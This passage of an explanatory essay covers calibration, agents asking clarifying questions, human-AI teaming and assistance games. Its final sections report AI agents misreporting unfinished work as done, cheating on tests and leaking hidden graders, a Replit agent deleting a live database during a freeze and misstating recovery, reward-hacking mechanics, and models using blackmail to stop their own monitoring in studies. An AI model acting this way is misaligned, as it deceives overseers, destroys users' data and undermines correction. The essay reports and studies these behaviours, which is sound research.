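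The most informative comparison involved three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate good answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had the same imitation training plus direct preference optimisation, was much worse calibrated, which suggests that preference training was the cause. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that direct preference optimisation led to the worst calibration of the methods it compared. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes one proposed explanation, "preference collapse", in which a model trained on preferences neglects alternative answers that might be correct.

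The example with answers A and B doesn't depend on a human evaluator, though. Automatic rewards have a similar effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small models. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. Rewards that included a Brier-type score for the model's confidence produced good calibration in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

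Reasoning can also disturb calibration without preference training. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models work through mathematics problems step by step, the models became underconfident. On easy problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the 50 replies was much lower than its accuracy.

The damage to calibration is reversible, at least in small models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that a round of supervised training restored good calibration in a 4-billion-parameter model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Training on the model's own correct solutions raised its score on school mathematics problems from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the original textbook-style solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

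Large commercial models have also become better calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues saw this improvement in recent models in their agent tests, and they take it as a sign that developers have been working on calibration deliberately. Training on preferences therefore does not have to produce overconfidence.

Those agents improved less at telling their successes from their failures, an ability that matters more once the reviewer has gone. If the system in the first table held back the lowest-rated fifth of its cases, but its ratings were unrelated to whether the outputs were correct, 40% of the outputs that took effect would still be wrong. The human reviewer who missed 65% of errors was more useful than such ratings, provided she passed most of the correct outputs.

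A shop might ask the model to check its own work instead of the clerk. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that weakens this idea: models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the same answer comes from the user.

### Whether agents ask when instructions are incomplete

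A system can be confident in its facts and still misinterpret the request. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They note that their theory doesn't cover such cases. When a request is ambiguous, the system needs to detect that before its confidence in any answer is useful.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that models trained to follow instructions tend to settle on one interpretation of an unclear question instead of asking for clarification. When told to ask, the models either asked about every question, including the clear ones, or asked so vaguely that the answer didn't supply the missing information. The researchers therefore treat when to ask and what to ask as separate skills, and train both.

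Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested how agents behave when nobody answers their questions. They prepared seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from an access log. One version had complete instructions. In the others, the goal, the context or the limits on permitted actions were ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

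A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and respected all the limits in the complete instructions, including any missing from the version it received. The last column of the table shows the estimated success rate if someone had answered the agents' questions. The researchers calculated this by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions.

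| Instructions | Finished | Respected the limits | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
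| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The agents were best at asking questions when the goal was missing. Answers to their questions would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to an estimated 36.6%. That estimate is generous in one way, because it assumes that the user's answer supplies everything that was missing. The gain implies that the agents asked in about a third of these runs, if the runs with questions would otherwise have failed and the tasks were of average difficulty.

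How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, but in only 8.5–10.7% in the other three. The models were the same, so their training can't explain this gap. If the agents' questions had been answered, NullClaw would have gone from 2.3 points behind Codex, the most successful harness, to 6.4 points ahead. Ranking harnesses by unattended success therefore penalises the one whose agents ask most, much as benchmarks penalise "I don't know". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for an answer can be right even though the task stays incomplete.

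Asking more questions doesn't always help an agent. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analysed 700 programming tasks with incomplete instructions, found that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. The extra answers also introduce irrelevant material, which offsets the benefit of the useful information. *LHAW* (2026) accounts for these drawbacks in its tests of long tasks. It gives agents a tool for questioning the user, varies the perceived burden of each question, and measures the improvement per question.

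For a business that runs agents unattended, the worst results in *AM-Bench* come from instructions that leave out limits. When the goal is missing, an agent usually leaves the job unfinished, and someone will notice in the morning. Agents that weren't given the limits finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, and broke at least one limit every time they finished. By the same reasoning as before, they asked in only about 4% of these runs.

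The zero success rate is partly due to the scoring, because the agents couldn't have known about a rule that nobody had given them. The scoring is still realistic, because the tasks included tools that opened protected information, and a company suffers the same harm from a breach whether or not it wrote the rule down. The ask-or-act threshold offers little protection, because the agent sees no sign in the request that a rule is missing, so its estimate of p stays high. A reviewer who knows the company's unwritten rules could catch the breach. A company without such a reviewer has to write the rules into the instructions or, for the most serious breaches, withhold the access that makes them possible.

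## How does assisting a person differ from doing the job alone?

A model can be a good assistant but a poor replacement for the person it assists, or the reverse. An assistant succeeds if the person ends up with a better result for less effort, whereas an unattended agent succeeds only if its own actions turn out well. Standard RLHF rewards the reply that an evaluator prefers, so it trains for neither kind of success.

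| | Approval of a reply | Person and system together | Unattended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training should maximise | The chance that an evaluator prefers the reply | The value of the final decision, minus the person's time and effort | The value of what the actions bring about, minus the harm they do |
| Who corrects errors | Nobody; an error lowers the rating only if the evaluator notices it | The person, if she notices | The agent or a fixed limit; otherwise the error takes effect |
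| What a question costs | Some approval, because the reply hasn't done the task | A few seconds of a person who is already there | A delay until someone is available, or a stopped run |

Suppose a shop's stock system can propose a bold order, which has a 60% chance of gaining $10 and otherwise loses $20, or a safe order, which always gains $3. If the system runs alone, it should choose the safe order, because the bold one loses $2 on average. If a buyer checks each proposal and rejects every bad one at no cost, bold proposals gain $6 on average, and they remain the better choice as long as she catches more than 62.5% of the bad ones. A system tuned to advise her would therefore lose money if it ran alone, while one tuned to run alone would miss the larger gains that her checking makes possible. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) gives the general rule that a system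 unsure of what the person wants must be more risk-averse when it acts than when it only advises, because nobody will stop its bad decisions.

### Accuracy where the person relies on it

A person who can do the task herself needs the system to be right only when she accepts its answer. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a training objective. In its model, the user sees a recommendation with a confidence level, and either accepts it or ignores it and solves the problem herself. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −β. Solving the problem herself subtracts λ for effort, and she gets it right with probability a.

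If the system's confidence is h, accepting is worth h − (1 − h)β on average, and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. She should therefore accept when

h ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

In this example, a clerk never makes a mistake (a = 1), a wrong refund costs as much as a right one is worth (β = 1), and the effort cost is λ = 0.1. She accepts only recommendations with at least 95% confidence. Two systems each advise her on 100 refunds. The steady system is 90% accurate and gives 90% confidence every time. The uneven system is correct on 70 refunds with 100% confidence, and guesses on the other 30 with 50% confidence.

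| | Steady system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Average value when running alone | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Average value with the clerk | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The steady system performs better alone but doesn't help the clerk, because she still redoes all 100 refunds. With the uneven system, she redoes only 30. Rabanser and colleagues measure this property, called discrimination, in agents. Here it helps the clerk more than five extra points of accuracy would.

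Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on two artificial datasets and four real ones, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They compared ordinary training for accuracy with training for the expected value of the team's decisions, using a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, which put the acceptance threshold at 75%. On the hospital data, training a linear classifier for team value instead of accuracy lowered its accuracy from 88.1% to 87.7% but raised the team's expected value from 0.694 to 0.760.

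On one of the credit datasets, the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 48.2%, which is about chance. The team's expected value still rose slightly, from 0.487 to 0.500. The classifier's confidence was low on every case, so the person did all the work, which has an expected value of exactly 0.5. By this measure the classifier was a better teammate than before, although it was too inaccurate to use unattended.

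These gains are less reliable than they look, because expected value rises with the classifier's confidence in the right answer. When the researchers measured the outcomes of the decisions instead, the team did worse on all four real datasets with both types of classifier. On the credit data, the value fell from 0.575 to 0.500, so the accurate classifier had been useful after all. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the data found classifiers with better outcomes, but the gains on real data were only 0.005 and 0.007, and on two of the four datasets the search overfitted and made the results worse.

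The experiments also had no human subjects. The simulated user is perfectly rational and trusts the stated confidence, but real confidence ratings can be inflated, which would lead her to accept too much. The work shows that accuracy and usefulness to a person can diverge, but not that developers gain much in practice by training for usefulness.

### Learning what the person wants while helping

The clerk and the classifier share a definition of a correct refund, but often a system doesn't know what the person wants. This is the central problem in assistance games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines such a game between a person and a robot that share one reward function. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents the person's preferences. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution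 over its possible values. Both act and observe each other's actions, and the robot updates its beliefs about θ as they go.

The robot's payoff is the person's actual reward, not her approval of its work, so it would gain nothing by hiding a failed installation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents this as the main advantage over RLHF, which can reward deception.

RLHF also separates learning from acting. On the podcast TalkRL, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes this design as two modules, one that works out what people want and another that does it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues argue that an agent should do both with a single policy. In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, without knowing whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry filling.

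Suppose she will be free in an hour. The dough takes 30 minutes, and filling and baking take another 60. A pie with the right filling is worth 10 and any other pie is worth 4.

| What the robot does | Expected value | Pie ready after |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the filling and starts | 6 | 90 minutes |
| Waits to ask, then starts | 10 | 150 minutes |
| Makes the dough, asks when she is free, then finishes | 10 | 120 minutes |

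An agent that must finish learning before it starts work has only the first two options. It can't do the part of the job that is needed whatever the answer is and leave the rest open, because that takes a plan that depends on an answer it doesn't have yet. A chat model trained with RLHF can still ask a question mid-conversation, although training on single replies discourages this.

In an assistance game, the person also has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

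If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5. Suppose all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start. Seeing two staples, the robot estimates θ at 0.25 on average and makes 90 more. If θ is really 0.48, their combined output is worth 47.8. Had she made one of each, the robot could have concluded that she had no strong preference and made 50 of each, for a total of 51. She would have lost 0.04 on her own items and gained 3.2 on the robot's. The best pair of policies has her make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. That covers only 11% of cases and raises the average total from 69.0 to 69.3. The benefit is small, but the example shows that watching someone do her normal work isn't always the best way to learn what she wants.

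During its turn in this game, the robot operates unattended for a short time and can learn nothing more about θ. Its best policy is therefore to maximise the reward averaged over its remaining beliefs, as if that average were known to be the true reward. RLHF does much the same with a fitted reward. Uncertainty about what the person wants makes an agent ask, wait or keep options open only if an answer can still arrive, as when a shop lets its overnight agent leave questions for the morning.

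### Why assistance games remain mostly theoretical

Planning in these games is hard because the robot must consider both what each action would achieve and what it would learn from the person's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the problem reduces to one with a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state, which is exponentially easier than the general case of two players with private information. The reduced problem still takes too long to solve while a robot is working, according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which gives an exact solution only for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

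*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026) describes efficient methods by which a person and an assistant can each learn a good policy over repeated rounds. The guarantee is limited to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable value. The pair's average shortfall from that level shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, and shrinks faster if the two agree on a simple code beforehand.

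Experiments with assistance games have been small. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that before 2025, most of these games had about ten or fewer possible reward parameters and took place on small grids, with goals such as collecting lemons. They used a building task in a world resembling the video game Minecraft instead, but that is still far simpler than a returns department.

The robot also needs a good model of how people behave, because it infers their preferences from their actions. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers a person who is still finding out what she likes. A robot that mistakes her early experiments for settled preferences will misjudge what she wants, and its help can leave her worse off than no help. A shop's agent would have to interpret several people. The customer wants a refund, the owner wants to keep the money when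 the policy allows it, and either may exaggerate. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that people with different aims may strategically mislead the robot, and studies how far they are deterred by what they must give up to do so.

The game also assumes a robot with explicit beliefs about θ, but developers train modern language models rather than writing beliefs into them. A model therefore has to learn from training to behave as though it were uncertain, and putting the game's equations into the training procedure doesn't guarantee that it will.

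### When the person makes the result worse

The previous section's formulas for a reviewer included the errors she stops but not the correct outputs she spoils. Experiments suggest the spoiled outputs can matter more. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

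They report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone.

| Results included | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
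| All | −0.23 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern. At identifying birds in photographs, the AI was 73% accurate and people were 81% accurate, but together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate and people were 55% accurate, but together they reached 69%, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine.

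A simple condition determines whether she helps. Let c be the share of the system's outputs that are correct, s the share of its wrong outputs that she puts right, and w the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. She improves on the system if

(1 − c) · s > c · w

For a reviewer to improve on a system that is 73% accurate, the share of its wrong answers she corrects must be more than 2.7 times the share of its correct answers she wrongly overrules. At 95% accuracy, it must be more than 19 times as large. If a clerk wrongly overrules 2% of the correct refunds from a system that is 95% accurate, she must correct 38% of the wrong ones to break even. Keeping a reviewer therefore becomes harder to justify by accuracy alone as systems improve.

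Most of the experiments measured only averages such as accuracy, which count every error equally. A clerk who mishandles ten small refunds but stops a $5,000 payment to the wrong account may lower accuracy and still be worth employing. The experiments also left out tasks that people and AI can do only together, and they predate agents. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The usual aids for that person, explanations and displays of the system's confidence, made no significant difference on average. This casts some doubt on the approach of Bansal and colleagues, whose user relies entirely on the displayed confidence.

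### Watching a system that rarely fails

A company can ask someone to watch a system and step in if something goes wrong, which falls between working with the system and leaving it alone. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this arrangement tends to fail. Engineers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including emergencies.

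Skills fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of watching, the expert may perform like the beginner, and she takes over just when the process is behaving oddly and requires more skill than usual. She also lacks the background knowledge that comes from running the process. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which someone who takes over suddenly cannot do.

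Attention fades too, and much faster. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a mostly unchanging display for only about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The automatic controls may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

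Suppose the shop whose clerk cut the software's error rate from 20% to 2% buys a new version that gets only 2% of refunds wrong by itself. If the clerk now sees so few errors that she no longer notices them, 2% of refunds will still go through wrong. The shop has paid for software that makes a tenth as many errors, but its final error rate hasn't changed, even though it may believe it has both good software and a careful clerk.

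Bainbridge's remedies are to give operators a period of manual control in each shift or regular practice on a simulator. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice at work. She also noted that the plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. A returns department could lose skills in the same way if its new clerks have never decided a refund themselves.

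Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and industrial experience and reports no experiment of her own. The comparison with office work is also imperfect, because a control-room operator may have seconds to react, while a clerk can take five minutes over a refund if her employer lets her. But Bainbridge also points out that if a company installs a system because it decides better than its staff, the staff have no good basis for judging its decisions. She calls the monitor's task in that case impossible. The hotel reviewers, who were 55% accurate, were in roughly that position.

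### Whether developers should aim for assistance

Economists also disagree about whether developers should build machines to assist people or replace them, though more because of wages than errors. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that researchers and companies put too much effort into machines that imitate people. Such machines replace workers, who lose their bargaining power, and wealth and influence pass to the technology's owners. Machines that let people do new things keep workers indispensable and can create more value, because they aren't limited to what people already do. He thinks researchers, businesses and policymakers all have too strong an incentive to favour replacement.

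Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reply in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating a task can augment the people who do the rest of the job. Satellite navigation automates route-finding, which London's taxi drivers spend years learning. This removed much of the advantage their knowledge gave them, but it also let many people who could already drive earn money from driving. On this view, developers needn't avoid automation, because its effect on inequality depends on whose tasks the machine takes over.

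The two sides are partly talking about different things. Brynjolfsson's concern is strongest when a machine takes over a whole job, and the reply works best when it takes over one task and leaves a valuable one to a person. A shop could let software look up orders and calculate the amounts due while clerks decide the disputed claims. The software would then be assisting the clerks in their job, but it would be doing the calculation alone, so the calculation would have to meet the stricter standard of reliability for work that nobody checks.

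Little evidence exists yet on how well dividing the work this way performs. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the result could easily be due to chance.

### How much people delegate now

Programmers have gone furthest in handing work over to AI, and the best data on how they do it come from one company's product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, users approve each action, but they can let the agent proceed without asking. New users turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience.

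Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be moving from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in, the role Bainbridge warned about. The interruptions suggest they are still paying attention. But unlike her operators, programmers can run tests and restore earlier versions of a file, and many still write code themselves.

The longest 0.1% of the agent's stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in length in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The typical stretch is much shorter. The increase was smooth across releases of new models, so Anthropic doubts that better models are the only cause. Users may also be learning to trust the agent, or giving it bigger tasks. The mix of users affects the figure too. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, notes a dip in early 2026, when the number of users suddenly doubled.

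Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Since success rose, the drop in interventions probably doesn't mean that people had stopped noticing errors. These users are unusually skilled, though, and others may not get the same results.

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". As one comparison, it cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest stretches of work in Claude Code last about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure measures how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model runs, and assumes a 50% success rate. It also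 comes from tests in which nobody interrupts and mistakes have no consequences. A programmer who can undo a failed attempt may accept a 50% success rate, but a shop paying refunds overnight would have good reason not to use that autonomy.

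## Is human feedback to blame for how agents behave when left alone?

The longer an agent works without interruption, the more its owner depends on the agent's own report of what it did. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long jobs, often without supervision, and found their reports badly misleading. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he writes that the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, and sometimes cheated without making it clear. Training on human approval can't be the whole cause, because agents also cheat when automatic checks replace people's ratings.

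### Unfinished work presented as finished

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote a plan that included these changes and tests for them. It then wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, added no interruptions and tested none of the new code. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

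Another time, Greenblatt had a model use an existing script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the task was done. He discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines.

He also used more copies of the model as reviewers. They assessed fairly simple jobs reasonably well. On hard jobs, they sometimes read a misleading write-up and concluded that the work had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the review more lenient. Runs in which the agent cheated accomplished less but looked better, so a reviewer's score could be a poor guide to real progress.

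This is the experience of one expert, Greenblatt, who often gave the models tasks that were near the limit of what they could manage and that no program could easily check. He expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He mostly reports impressions, although on some kinds of task he saw cheating in well over half of the runs. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, oversells its work less. He says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie.

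### How cheating distorts the measurements

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs with cheating.

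| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The lowest figure is the most relevant for a business, because a run that cheats hasn't done the job. It may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

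MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes another METR report, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric. MIRI is a research institute that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, but the figure is METR's. Neither result measures how often these models would cheat on routine work such as refunds.

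Anthropic's own reports on its newer models are more favourable. Its July 2026 system card, a report published with a model, says that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain improper access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task.

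Even if only 0.01% of completions included an attempt to get around restrictions, and these attempts were independent, about a tenth of runs with 1,000 completions would include at least one. The attempts probably cluster in a few difficult tasks, so fewer runs would include one, but those tasks would be riskier.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform writes programs from plain-language requests. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* adds that the agent reportedly made up test results and data, and wrongly said that the deletion could not be undone.

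The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback function that also reversed database changes. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, tried the rollback and recovered his data. If he had believed the agent's false report, he would have permanently lost data that he could have recovered.

The faults in this case probably had different causes. A reward for appearing successful could explain the made-up test results, because a passing test looks like progress. It doesn't explain the deletion, which made the agent look worse. The false statement about the rollback may have come from ignorance of the product. The public account comes largely from Lemkin's posts, which record what the agent did but not how its developers trained it.

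An agent's own explanations can't settle the question either. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin's agent wrote an apology email at his request, and that he found lies or half-truths in that too. When Opus 4.5 told Greenblatt that it had been looking for an excuse to stop, he gave that explanation little more weight than another AI's reading of the same record.

### What an automatic check rewards

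With verifiable rewards, the evaluator's taste no longer affects the reward as it does with human approval. A test suite gives no credit for a confident tone or for agreeing with the user. But an agent can still pass the tests without doing the task. Suppose a developer trains a refund agent with a check that looks for an order marked "refund paid". The agent earns the reward by marking the order, whether or not the customer gets the money, so partial observability remains a problem when the evaluator is a program.

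One common training method, group relative policy optimisation, shows how a cheat gets established. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program scores each one. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which in the simplest version is

advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts. Seven are honest programs that fail and get a reward of 0. The eighth ends the test run before any test can fail. The checking program counts this as a pass and gives it a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.125, so the cheat has an advantage of 0.875 and each honest attempt has an advantage of −0.125. Training strengthens the cheat exactly as it would have strengthened a correct program. If the seven honest programs had passed too, every advantage would have been zero and training would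 not have strengthened the cheat.

If an honest attempt passes with probability q and the cheat always passes, cheating earns 1 − q more reward on average. That difference is 0.1 on problems the model solves nine times in ten, and 0.9 on problems it solves one time in ten. The incentive to cheat is therefore much stronger on hard tasks, which fits Greenblatt's observation that cheating is more common on very hard tasks. A flawed check and a lack of ability also aren't fully separate explanations for cheating, because the flaw matters most on tasks the model usually fails.

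Models can cheat without intending to deceive. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies models that can edit both a program and the tests that grade it, a setup other researchers have documented in real training. It attributes the resulting reward hacking purely to the incentives and a badly specified goal. However, its test bed covers only this weakness, not web agents or work that a model grades in words.

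### Learning what the check accepts

An agent might learn a single trick that passes a check, or it might learn something more general about the check itself. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for this more general learning in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained language models on about 3,200 programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that the models could cheat in three ways, for instance by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. They measured whether the programs worked with a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward.

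In the main results, the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49% around step 100 of training, then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the programs were outright cheats.

Beigi and colleagues also tracked three abilities during training: judging whether a program really solves the problem, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and working out how to exploit the difference. They measured these by showing the model finished programs and having two other language models score its assessments. The abilities improved in that order, all before cheating became common. The scores also predicted which versions of the model would later cheat heavily, even while those versions still cheated rarely.

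The model's reasoning about a sorting problem changed in a similar way. At step 20, the model sorted the list. At step 40, it used the object that equals everything and called this a valid solution. By step 140, it wrote that the trick didn't sort anything, then added, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

When the researchers blocked some of the loopholes, the models switched to others that still earned reward. Rewarding truly correct programs suppressed the cheating, but it quickly resumed when the flawed tests were restored. The researchers also found patterns of internal activity linked to the three abilities. Removing these patterns reduced cheating and left most of the model's programming skill intact, which suggests that they helped cause the cheating rather than merely accompanying it.

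An agent can therefore learn to predict and exploit its evaluator even when the evaluator is only a program. But the experiment used deliberately flawed tests, so it doesn't show how flawed the checks in commercial training are.

### Whether the cheating spreads

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved badly in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research. A company whose agent rigs programming tests should therefore consider that it may also behave badly in other work.

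Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this effect in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass by ending the run early or by hard-coding the expected answers, and its instructions hinted at both tricks. As a control, they trained other copies in an environment with the loopholes closed.

The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, a trading assistant could gain influence by inventing a rule violation and blaming it on a human colleague. In another, an assistant could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor it. The researchers combined these results with eight other measures into a single score. Misaligned behaviour rose when the models began cheating in training, and it didn't rise in runs where the models never learned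 to cheat.

How far the misbehaviour spread depended on how the instructions described the cheating. When the instructions called it acceptable, the models still cheated but scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. The reward for cheating hadn't changed, so it can't account for the wider misbehaviour on its own. Jose and Stastny suggest that models already associate cheating with general bad character from the text they learned from, and that training on one strengthens the other.

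Other researchers have found a weaker or less consistent effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the Anthropic study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In one setting, the instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. All four learned to cheat anyway, for most strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. But the effect on other behaviour was inconsistent. One model framed the colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a set of general questions. The largest model hardly changed in one setting and became significantly better behaved in another.

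*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also compared a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat with one that hadn't, using three sets of questions designed to reveal deception. It presents the results as suggestive evidence that cheating leads to some misaligned behaviour. Together, these studies support a real but unreliable effect. A model that cheats on programming tasks may also misbehave elsewhere, but a shop can't infer from that cheating that the model will falsify refunds.

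### When another model does the grading

No program can decide whether a market report is sound or a research project is thorough, but a developer can have another language model score the work against written instructions. If the grading model is given only the finished report, it can easily miss an omission that the report doesn't mention.

Suppose an agent reaches a difficult part of a job. It has a chance q of doing that part correctly, and the grader always approves correct work. If it fails and admits this, the grader approves with probability v. If it leaves the part out and says nothing, the grader approves with probability f. Honest effort then earns approval with probability

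q + (1 − q)v

and silent omission earns it with probability f. If q is 40% and v is 20%, honest effort succeeds 52% of the time, so omission pays if the grader misses more than 52% of omissions. If the part is harder and q is only 10%, omission pays once the grader misses more than 28%.

This resembles what Greenblatt suspects happened to Opus 4.5. The parts it skipped were typically those where it was more likely to make mistakes and where no program could easily check the result. He guesses that training rewarded it for leaving out anything that might visibly fail and for not mentioning the omission. He thinks that poor grading of hard-to-check tasks is the main cause of the behaviour he saw, but that some of it might remain even if developers perfected the rewards.

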